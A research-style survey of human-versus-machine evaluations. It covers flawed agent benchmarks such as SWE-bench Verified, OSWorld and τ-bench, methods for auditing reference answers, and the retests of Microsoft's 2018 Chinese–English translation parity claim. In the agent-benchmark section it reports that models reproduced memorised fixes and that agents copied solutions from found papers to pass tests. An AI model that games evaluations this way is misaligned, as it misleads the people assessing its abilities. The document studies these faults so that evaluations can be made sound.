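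Comparisons between people and speech recognisers give mixed results on damaged recordings and unusual voices. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people extracted licence plate numbers from damaged radio audio more accurately than Google's recogniser in every condition, but Whisper was more accurate than people in one. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker whose speech strangers can't understand. The best of the speaker's four assistants still understood isolated phrases significantly better than the recogniser did.

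Machines also have trouble when several people talk at once. *MS-Bench* (2026) reports that current systems assigned only 31 to 63% of overlapping speech to the right speaker. It gives no human figure, but a system with this weakness would be a poor choice for taking minutes in meetings where people often talk over each other.

### Wrong answers in tests of agents

Many tests of agents use a program to score the work, even when a task has several correct solutions. The program may compare the agent's work with a stored answer, check what changed in a database, or run tests on the agent's code. Such a check can fail correct work if whoever wrote it thought of only one solution. It can also pass incomplete work if it covers too little.

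In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, a model must repair a fault in real software, and tests that the model can't see then check the repair. OpenAI built it in 2024 from an older set of problems, and three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI's later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

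They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that the earlier model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set if the other 362 are all sound. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would then score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure honest progress.

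GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. All three models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet a requirement missing from the problem description, just as a transcriber can score better by repeating the reference transcript's mistakes.

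OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole benchmark), while panels of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

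By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. These passes may come from weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions, and the score doesn't distinguish them from good work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Tests closer to office work have similar faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. The recorded verdict was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%, margin of error 10 to 22%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task correctly. In the other seven, a fault in the task or its environment had blocked the agent. One of those agents met a broken search engine and then a CAPTCHA.

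If a benchmark wrongly rejected work at that rate, correcting the errors would add about four points to an agent's recorded success rate of 60%. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could still be above 10%. They examined only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often an agent passed without doing the work.

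In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular tests and found errors in both directions. Seven had unreliable scoring and seven had faulty tasks. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In those tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program accepts any outcome that leaves the database unchanged.

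In OSWorld, a test of desktop work, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points. Such errors may not cancel out, and they may affect some agents more than others. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a test in which agents turn questions into database queries, and the new ranking only weakly resembled the old one.

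Agents can also find the answers while they work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined records of agents' work on 15 tests for leaks and other faults that could affect the score. The share of records with such faults ranged from zero on five tests to 67% (331 of 494) on a science test, where agents mostly found the paper a question came from and copied its solution. For several tests, the researchers examined only suspicious records, so the rates for those tests don't describe the tests as a whole.

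### How to check a reference

An audit should start with a random sample of all the items, including those the agent passed. Reviewers who check only failures will find the errors that hurt the agent and miss those that helped it, so their corrections can only raise its score. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share of faulty items. If 20 of 200 sampled items are faulty, the rate for the whole test is probably between 7% and 15%.

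At least two experts should then solve each item independently, without seeing the reference or anyone else's answer. An expert who sees an answer first may accept a mistake in it. Gref and colleagues saved money by giving three people the same machine transcript to correct, but an error that all three overlooked would appear in every version and look like agreement. Solving items from scratch is expensive when the tasks are long. At seven hours each, the average for GDPval tasks, 200 items would take two experts a combined 2,800 hours. Evaluators may only be able to afford a smaller sample, with a wider margin of error.

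Where the answers differ, a reviewer should decide which are correct without knowing who produced them. *TalkTag* (2026), a study of software that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, used this method. The reviewer saw the original sentence and the candidate answers, and labelled each answer correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. The researchers revealed which answers came from the reference and which from the model only after the review. For office work, somebody would also have to remove names and put the files into the same format, because an agent's slides may be easy to recognise.

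If an item has several correct answers, the scoring should accept all of them. If experts can't agree on any correct answer, it is better to drop the item than to choose one expert's answer. Artificial Analysis removed a whole collection of meeting recordings from its speech test because correcting the transcripts would have required too many judgement calls.

The auditors should then rescore both the people and the machine against the corrected reference, and publish the old and new scores for each. Faria and colleagues published only the new scores for the human services, so readers can't tell whether the old references had lowered people's scores more or less than machines' scores. The difference could easily matter in an office, because if a company takes its "right answers" from its own clerks' records, the clerks' habits count as correct and an agent loses points for any sensible alternative.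 A test such as GDPval, which has no stored answer, needs a similar check of the professionals' own work, because an agent can beat a faulty deliverable without being especially good.

Finally, the auditors should publish each change with the reason for it, so that others can dispute it. Faria and colleagues released their corrected references publicly. Published answers to agent tasks, however, can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI suggests protecting such files with passwords. Test developers could also show the changes to outside reviewers first and publish them in full after retiring the tasks. They should repeat the audit while the test is in use, because websites change and solutions leak. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites the history of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that a single human review isn't enough.

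## Retesting the 2018 claim about Chinese–English news translation

Microsoft's translation test had no reference answers to correct, so its critics examined where the Chinese text came from, who the judges were and how much of each article the judges could read. Three teams retested the same human and machine translations, and all three found the human ones better.

### Microsoft's test

Hassan and colleagues used newstest2017, a set of 2,001 sentences of online news. It was prepared for 2017 by the organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition for translation systems. The set came with an English translation, but they knew that it contained errors. They paid a vendor for two new ones, one translated from scratch and one in which people corrected the output of Google Translate. The system's developers didn't have access to either of the new translations.

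The bilingual judges were crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. They scored sentences from different articles in mixed order. In each round, 15 workers spent about two hours apiece judging, and three workers did each task.

| English translation | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New professional translation | 68.5 |
| Google output corrected by people | 67.3 |
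| Best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Translation published with the test | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues called the translation published with the test "crowd-sourced", but in their call for entries, WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the organisers had promised professional translation. Hassan and colleagues pointed out that translation vendors sometimes pass work on to crowd workers, so both descriptions may be true. A buyer who pays for professional translation may therefore not get it.

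The scores in the table combine three rounds in which nearly the same judges scored the same sample of sentences. Hassan and colleagues also ran three rounds on fresh samples. After adjustment for harsh and lenient judges, the new professional translation came first in all three, leading the table's top system by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these leads was statistically significant, and the researchers chose not to pool the samples because pooling might have distorted the adjustment. But three leads in the same direction hinted that human translators were still slightly ahead.

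The researchers limited their claim to the particular human translations they had bought, and said it didn't mean that the system was better than people or free of errors. They checked 500 of the system's sentences and found wrong words in 7.6%, missing words in 5.5% and mistakes in names in 4.4%.

Microsoft made a bolder claim in its public announcement, that the system could translate sentences of news "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". Two of the researchers were more careful in the same announcement. Arul Menezes described the test as a "best-case situation", with a lot of data for the language pair and fairly common vocabulary in the news. Ming Zhou said the team had not yet tested the system on real-time news.

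Hassan and colleagues also released the system's output, the two new human translations and every judge's scores. They deserve credit for this, because few companies that announce a human-level result make it so easy to check, and without the release other researchers couldn't have retested the claim on the same translations.

### Half of the Chinese text began in English

WMT's organisers took equal samples of Chinese and English news and had each translated into the other language, which gave them one test set for both directions at no extra cost. So 1,001 of the "Chinese" sentences in Microsoft's test came from Chinese newspapers, and the other 1,000 were translations of English news.

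For those 1,000 sentences, Microsoft's translators and its system both turned a Chinese translation back into English. One English article began, "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). WMT's translator put this into clumsy Chinese that implied the loft was carrying out the makeover. Microsoft's human translator then wrote, "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA." The system wrote, "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover." Judges might understandably prefer the system's version.

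Translated text is called translationese. Translators tend to simplify, spell out what the original only implied and choose conventional wording, which should make the text easier for a machine to translate again. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) compared about 22,000 words from each half of the test in *Attaining the Unattainable?*. The ratio of distinct words to total words was 13% higher in the text first written in Chinese. The two halves contain different articles, so some of this gap could come from their subjects.

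Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in the WMT competitions of 2017 and 2018. In all 16 translation directions, judges gave systems higher average scores on sentences originally written in the target language. The difference ranged from 1.7 points for Russian to English to 18 points for English to Latvian. For Chinese to English it was 3.6 points, and 28 of the 30 systems scored higher on these sentences. Zhang and Toral, in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, also found that such sentences inflated scores and in some cases changed the ranking of systems.

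In a competition between machines this may do little harm, since most of them gain together. It matters more when people are one of the competitors, because they may not gain as much. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split Microsoft's published scores by the language in which each sentence had begun:

| Translation | First written in Chinese | First written in English | Both |
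|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Microsoft's best system | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |

The system scored 9.5 points higher on sentences originally written in English than on those originally written in Chinese, while the professional translation scored only 2.9 points higher. Microsoft's tie therefore averaged a human lead on the Chinese half and a machine lead on the English half. These figures are imprecise because the judges in those rounds scored only 92 different sentences from the Chinese half and 89 from the English half, about nine times each.

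The half of the test set originally written in Chinese is the half that matters for most uses, because people who need a Chinese newspaper in English rarely give the system articles that were first written in English.

Tests of office work can become too easy in a similar way. In the invented example, somebody had already matched the invoices to the right orders.

### Professional translators and other bilingual judges

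Toral and colleagues then had new judges compare the translations of 49 articles (503 sentences). Of these, 41 articles (299 sentences) had first appeared in Chinese and eight longer ones (204 sentences) in English.

Two of the five judges were professional translators, one a native speaker of Chinese and the other of English. The other three were language technology researchers who spoke native Chinese and advanced English but had no training as translators. One of these researchers judged only the first 18 articles.

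The judges went through each article in order. For each sentence, they saw the Chinese, the Chinese sentences before and after it, and three English versions: Microsoft's professional translation, the output of Microsoft's best system, and the output of Google Translate. They ranked the three versions, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave three pairwise comparisons, for a total of 6,675.

They turned these comparisons into scores with TrueSkill, a method developed to rate video game players. The scores have no natural unit, but a bigger gap between two translations means judges preferred one more consistently.

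| Sentences and judges | Professional translation | Microsoft's system | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences, all judges | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 |
| First written in Chinese, all judges | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 |
| First written in English, all judges | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 |
| First written in Chinese, professional translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 |
| First written in Chinese, other judges | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 |

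The professional translation was significantly better than the system on text first written in Chinese. On text first written in English, the system was ahead, but not significantly, and that result is based on only eight articles.

The professional translation also ranked significantly higher across all 503 sentences, even though 204 of them were originally written in English. Translationese therefore can't be the only reason this result differs from Microsoft's. The judges were also different people, who ranked translations instead of scoring them one by one and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences.

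To separate the effect of translationese from these other changes, Toral and colleagues reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's judges, using statistical models that allowed for sentence length and for differences between individual judges and sentences. On the half of the test first written in Chinese, the professional translation led by about five points out of 100. This lead was significant when that half was modelled alone but narrowly missed significance in a model of the whole test. On the other half, the lead disappeared. The original language of the text therefore mattered even with Microsoft's judges and its sentence-by-sentence scoring.

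The professional translators saw a much bigger gap between human and machine translation than the non-expert judges did (1.05 against 0.38 on the TrueSkill scale), and only the professionals' gap was statistically significant. If Toral and colleagues had hired only non-experts, they might have reported a tie.

The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the non-experts did. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the non-experts.

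Both figures are low, and the difference between them is less certain than it looks. They cover only the 18 articles that all five people judged. Over all 49 articles, kappa was 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the two non-experts who finished. Because only two professionals took part, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to their training and how much to the two individuals. The paper acknowledges that five judges and one language direction were a limited basis for its conclusions.

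Toral and colleagues also had native speakers of English and Chinese read the human translations closely. Most of WMT's Chinese sentences contained grammatical errors or mistranslated names. Many of the English sentences Microsoft had bought used the wrong word order or tense, or lacked a preposition. One contained the phrase "take a look of". Another misspelled Los Angeles as "Los Angles" and left out "downtown" and "history".

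They suspected, without proving it, that inexperienced translators had done the work or that somebody had carelessly corrected machine output. Hassan and colleagues had the translators instructed not to use online translation engines and reported that few of the sentences matched machine output. The published examples also all come from the half of the test set originally written in English, where translators had to work from a poor Chinese translation.

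Weak human translations would make parity easier to reach. The system still scored below the human translations on text first written in Chinese, so if those translations were below normal professional quality, the system trailed good professionals by more than the measured gap.

### Single sentences and whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether judges had missed the system's errors because they saw each sentence on its own. They compared Microsoft's professional translation with the output of its best system, using only the 123 articles in the test that had first appeared in Chinese, which have about eight sentences each.

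The researchers hired professional translators through ProZ, an online marketplace for freelancers. Each had at least three years' experience, and the average was almost 14. Four of them saw the Chinese text with both translations and chose the one that expressed its meaning more adequately. Another four saw only the two English translations and chose the better text. Both groups could also declare a tie.

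Every judge compared 50 whole articles and 104 single sentences. To catch anyone who wasn't reading, the researchers added items in which they had shuffled most of the words of one translation. The judges missed only six of these 168 checks, each time by rating the two translations equal.

The table gives the share of verdicts, in percent.

| What the judges compared | System better | Equal | Professional translation better |
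|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5 | 9.1 | 41.4 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0 | 11.0 | 52.0 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 31.7 | 17.3 | 51.0 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22.0 | 28.5 | 49.5 |

Like Microsoft's crowd workers, the professional translators showed no significant preference between the machine and professional translations when judging the meaning of single sentences. They significantly preferred the professional translation when judging the meaning of whole articles.

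Someone who judges one sentence at a time can't tell when a translation changes a name between sentences. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads the system's whole translation may think it is about three different apps.

The system was bound to make mistakes of this kind because it translated each sentence separately. A system that processed the whole article first might keep the name consistent, so we can't infer from this experiment how such a system would compare with people.

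The evidence on context is weaker than it appears in the table. Läubli and colleagues excluded the single-sentence verdicts of two of the four judges in each group, because those judges had also read articles containing some of the same sentences. In the group that judged meaning, the two excluded judges had preferred the professional translation by 98 verdicts to 76. Including their verdicts would make the total 184 to 179, still a tie but closer to the result for whole articles. Excluding them was reasonable, since the articles might have helped the judges spot errors, but it means the sentence figures come from only two people in each group.

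The judges also often disagreed with each other. When they compared the meaning of whole articles, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.13. One judge never called two articles equal, while another did so for 15 of the 50. Läubli and colleagues hadn't told them how to weigh different kinds of error, so each judge had to decide what made a translation better.

The researchers had expected fluent English to be the machine's strength, but judges rating the quality of the English preferred the professional translation even on single sentences. One possible explanation is that most of the judges of meaning were native Chinese speakers and were more forgiving of English that followed the Chinese closely.

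### A larger retest with Microsoft's scoring method

Graham and colleagues agreed with both teams about translationese and context but criticised their methods. Each team used few judges, whose agreement was low, and asked them to rank translations. WMT had dropped ranking partly because judges agreed so little. A defender of Microsoft's claim could have blamed the new result on the ranking method.

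They therefore went back to direct assessment, the method Microsoft had used. Crowd workers scored the sentences of each article in their original order, and all the articles had first appeared in Chinese. The 131 workers produced 13,214 scores, and the researchers kept the half that came from workers who passed the quality checks.

Across about 900 different sentences per translation, the professional translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's best system averaged 76.5, a significant difference. Google output corrected by people scored 76.6, practically the same as Microsoft's system.

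This result is probably the best evidence against the parity claim, because it doesn't depend on a handful of judges or on switching from scores to rankings. It also shows that crowd workers can detect the gap, at least when they see enough sentences in context.

### Five recommendations

Members of the first two teams and other researchers presented the teams' results alongside new experiments in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). The paper makes five recommendations.

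"Attaining the Unattainable?" recommends testing on text originally written in the source language, because the professional translation beat the machine translation on original Chinese but not on Chinese translated from English. It also recommends professional translators as judges, because they found a significant difference between the two translations where non-experts didn't. The evidence for this second recommendation is weaker, since it comes from two professionals and three non-experts.

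The paper recommends that judges assess whole documents, because the professional translators noticed a difference in meaning only when they did so. It also recommends assessing the quality of the English separately from the meaning. Judges who saw only the English preferred the human version in every comparison, including those in which judges of meaning found no clear difference between the human and machine translations.

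The last recommendation is not to edit the human translations heavily for fluency. To test this, the researchers bought another professional translation of the Chinese articles from a different vendor, whose service included a check by a native English speaker. Professional translators then compared it with the output of Microsoft's system and with the professional translation Microsoft had bought.

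Judges rating the English preferred the edited translation to the system's by 61% to 18% on whole articles. But when they judged meaning, its lead was 50% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant. The editing had apparently removed some of the content. For example, one edited sentence left out that meetings between two companies had taken place recently.

According to the paper, such editing can make a human translation "indistinguishable" from a machine's in accuracy. The paper's figures for single sentences don't fit this so well. Judges comparing meaning preferred the edited translation in 46.6% of 416 verdicts and the system's in 34.6%, a difference that would be significant by the paper's own test. The paper's advice still makes sense, because the older translation clearly conveyed the meaning better than the edited one.

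Judges' preferences were more lopsided between the two human translations than between human and machine. On the meaning of whole articles, judges preferred the older human translation to the edited one by 64% to 27%, but preferred the same older translation to the system's by only 52% to 37%. The two comparisons used different judges, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a company that compares its system with "professional translation" could get different results depending on which vendor it hires.

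A bilingual member of the team also looked for errors in 150 sentences from each translation, without knowing who or what had produced them. The table gives the number of sentences with each kind of error.

| Error | Microsoft's professional translation | Edited professional translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Mistake in a name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
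| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The system made more errors of every kind in the table than the professional translation it had supposedly matched, which supports the judges' preferences. But more than half of the sentences in the professional translation also had errors.

This reader found wrong words in 57% of the system's sentences, whereas Hassan and colleagues found them in 7.6%. The samples differed, and Microsoft's included text originally written in English, which is easier to translate, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold gap. One reader was evidently much stricter than the other. An error rate like Microsoft's therefore means little unless the same person also checks the human translations.

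In 2019, WMT began using only text originally written in the source language and showing judges the surrounding context. Human translators then significantly outscored an English–Czech system that had beaten them the year before.

### What the retests refuted and what they left standing

The retests refuted the claim that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as the professionals it was compared with. Each experiment had weaknesses, but they weren't all the same. For text originally written in Chinese, professionals preferred the human translation both when ranking sentences and when comparing whole articles, and a large group of crowd workers gave it higher scores. It also contained fewer errors.

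The retests showed that a tie on mixed, isolated sentences didn't justify the announcement that Microsoft's system could translate news sentences as well as a person. They didn't show that Hassan and colleagues had miscounted or misreported anything. Microsoft's crowd workers did give the human and machine translations similar scores, and experienced professionals also had trouble telling them apart by the meaning of single sentences. Läubli and colleagues said in 2018 that their different result didn't imply an error by Microsoft's team, since they had used a different test.

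The system had also made real progress. Judges in Toral and colleagues' test rated it far above Google Translate, whatever the original language of the text. In Graham and colleagues' test, it did as well as Google output that people had corrected. A publisher that paid for such corrections could have saved money by using the new system, even though it hadn't reached human parity.

Graham and colleagues limited their conclusion to one system and one set of news articles, so the retests don't show that machines in general fell short of human translators. The 2018 research system translated each sentence without using the rest of the article. Its failure to match human translators is not evidence about later systems that can process a whole article.

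## Choosing the judges

Anyone claiming that a machine matches professionals needs affordable judges who can see the errors that matter. Crowd workers are cheap and quick, while professional translators cost more. But in one retest of Microsoft's system, the professionals saw a clear difference between the machine and human translations that other bilingual judges didn't.

Crowd workers weren't always a bad choice. Läubli and colleagues point out that the studies supporting their use tested older translation systems. Almost anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but it takes more skill to notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

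### Marking errors one by one

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark individual errors instead of giving each sentence an overall score. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework of error types that researchers can adapt.

The judge reads the translation beside the original document, highlights each error, and labels its type (such as mistranslation, omission or grammar) and severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning.

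Each major error adds 5 penalty points and each minor error adds 1, but minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, which is also the maximum because judges mark no more than five errors in a segment, usually a sentence. A perfect translation scores 0.

Suppose a German article reports that a company announced plans on Tuesday to cut 2,000 jobs. A machine translates this as "The company will create 2,000 jobs, it has announced on Tuesday" and leaves out the full stop. A judge marks "create" as a major mistranslation (5 points), "has announced" as a minor grammar error (1 point) and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. If a second judge overlooks the grammar error and gives 5.1, the average of the two scores is 5.6.

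A clumsy translation that got the job cuts right might have three minor errors and score 3. Someone who read only the English could easily prefer the first version.

The weights are a matter of choice. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable. The MQM standard recommends 10 for a major error and 100 for a critical one. The researchers left out the critical category because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. In office work, that category may matter most, since paying the wrong account is far more than five times as bad as an awkward phrase.

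### The same translations with different judges

Freitag and colleagues applied this method to 20 translations from the 2020 WMT competition, ten from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. People produced five of them. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment.

To find out how much the results depended on the judges and how much on the scoring method, the researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the rank of each human translation.

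| Human translation | Competition's own judges | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, reworded | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English A | Not judged | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Professionals ranked all five human translations above every machine, whether they used a simple 0–6 scale or marked errors. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked at least one machine above three of the five human translations. The choice of judges therefore mattered more than the choice of method.

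The error marks suggest that the crowd workers had missed major errors. In Chinese–English, the human translations lost 2.71 and 2.81 points per segment for major errors, while the machine translations lost 4.26 to 5.08. For minor errors, the human translations lost 0.74 and 0.82 points and the machine translations lost 0.75 to 0.81, so a judge who noticed only minor errors would have found almost no difference.

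Linguists made the reworded German translation by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as they could. The competition's judges ranked it last, and the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that differ from the reference. Judges of office work could also mark down a sound but unusual solution.

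Professional judges also differ in how harshly they mark. For Chinese–English translation, the harshest judge gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50. If the harshest had marked only human translations and the most lenient only machine ones, the machines would probably have scored better. The researchers prevented this by having each judge mark all ten translations of the same documents.

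Expert judging of translations is affordable. MQM's guidelines estimate that three judges can rate a segment for about a dollar in total. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, which at that price would cost roughly $320 and $1,240. They also found it better to rate three consecutive sentences from many documents than long passages from a few. Expert judging of office work is much more expensive, since a single comparison in GDPval took over an hour.

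### The superhuman claim of 2019

At the 2019 WMT competition, a Facebook system outscored a human translation from English to German. It also tied with human translations from English to Russian and from German to English. The organisers had stopped using source texts that were themselves translations, but their judges were still crowd workers and translation researchers.

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) repeated the comparisons with 14 judges, eight of whom were translators. The judges saw the human and machine versions side by side and could consult the whole original document.

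From English to Russian, translators and other judges both significantly preferred the human translation. From English to German, translators preferred the human version in 36.9% of comparisons and the machine's in 34.9%, with the rest ties. The other judges favoured the machine's by 42.3% to 36.7%. Neither difference was significant. Toral concluded that the superhuman claim was wrong but that the system had reached parity. However, only two translators judged English to German, and they leaned in opposite directions.

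There were two human translations from German to English. The two translators among the judges rated the machine about equal to one and significantly worse than the other. The only other judge preferred the machine to both, by 59% to 22% and 66% to 19%.

The competition's judges scored the machine's translation and the better of two human translations, using the weaker human one as the reference. The machine's wording was much closer to that reference, so the better human translation probably lost points just for being worded differently.

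Toral also raises a fair objection to expert judges. Most people who use machine translation aren't translators, so perhaps a difference that only translators notice shouldn't count. This is reasonable for style but less reasonable for meaning, because people who need a translation usually can't read the original. The reader of the German article in the example has no way to know that the company is cutting jobs.

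### Where human translations rank now

Human translations no longer reliably come first, even with better judges. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported that for seven of 11 language pairs, human translations were in the top group, which contains the best translations that the judges' scores can't clearly separate.

For English–Hindi, one of the other four pairs, an automatic check had given the human translation a low score, but the vendor claimed it was flawless. The judges later put the translation in the third group.

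A top group can be large. In 2024, both English–German human translations and the English–Spanish one were in the top group. But *REBEAL*, which ranks translations by separate MQM error marking, puts the German ones sixth and ninth of 19 and the Spanish one eighth of 15.

In 2025 the organisers made the test harder by using a program to estimate how difficult news, speech and social media texts were to translate, then keeping the hardest ones. For most language pairs, judges marked major and minor errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100.

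The table gives the results from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) for the 15 language pairs with a human translation. Negative scores are MQM error points, so scores closer to zero are better. A range of ranks means the judges' scores didn't clearly separate the human translation from the systems ranked near it.

| Language pair | Judges | Human translation | Best machine | Human rank |
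|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Japanese | Professional translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Japanese–Chinese | Professional translators | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English–Korean | Professional translators | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English–Chinese | Professional translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
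| English–Czech | Linguists, researchers and students | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | Linguists, researchers and students | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| Czech–German | Linguists, researchers and students | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Selected bilingual crowd workers | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| English–Maasai | Selected bilingual crowd workers | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | Selected bilingual crowd workers | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
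| English–Ukrainian | Selected bilingual crowd workers | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English–Serbian | Selected bilingual crowd workers | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English–Russian | Selected bilingual crowd workers | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

Professional translators or linguists judged six of the 15 pairs and put the human translation in the top group for five of them. Other judges put it in the top group for one of the remaining nine.

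This fits the earlier evidence that professionals notice more machine errors, but doesn't confirm it, because the languages also differ. Machines have much less Icelandic and Estonian text to learn from, for example, so they may be worse at those languages. Professionals also don't always prefer human translations. On English–Chinese, they scored ten machines higher than the human translation.

The human translations also varied in quality. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals made them, but without the careful editing that published or sworn translations may get. The Russian translation scored lowest in an automatic check of 13 human translations, so the best machine's 13-point lead on that language pair may be partly due to a weak human translation.

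Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they were careful. The two judges of English–Ukrainian translations spent an average of 23 seconds on each segment of roughly 80 words, barely enough time to read the English once, though they may already have known it from judging another translation. Their scores correlated at 0.64. The 40 judges of English–Japanese translations took almost four times as long per segment, but their scores correlated at only 0.28.

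The judges of Egyptian Arabic had an agreement score of 0.96. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and judges who all penalise this will agree closely even if they differ on everything else.

A translation researcher rechecked 40 of the English–Serbian documents and found that the official judges had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. In the researcher's own marking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly ahead of the human translation, but two other systems that had beaten the human translation in the official results were about level with it.

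The researcher also marked passages that were exceptionally natural and kept the full meaning. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. Counting only errors gives a translator no credit for them.

WMT (2026) planned to evaluate many language pairs that year without any human translation. For a related task, it said that any references would be machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. Such a test can rank machines, but it can't show how they compare with a translator who works without machine translation.

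### Expert judges of agents' work

Judges of agents' work can state a preference, check the work against a rubric, or mark errors as in MQM. A rubric is a list of points that the work must satisfy, often with a weight for each.

Suppose a bank asks a professional and an agent for a memo on a loan. The agent's memo is better organised, but it uses an interest rate of 5.4% from an old file instead of the current 6.4%. An expert asked to choose between the memos may prefer the agent's without opening the file. A rubric would catch the mistake only if its author had thought to include a line such as "uses the current interest rate". An expert asked to mark errors might find it without that prompt, provided they check the source files.

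If the wrong rate counts as a critical error worth 100 points and the professional's memo has six minor errors worth 1 point each, the two memos score 100 and 6. In a preference test, the memo with the wrong rate would count as a single loss at worst.

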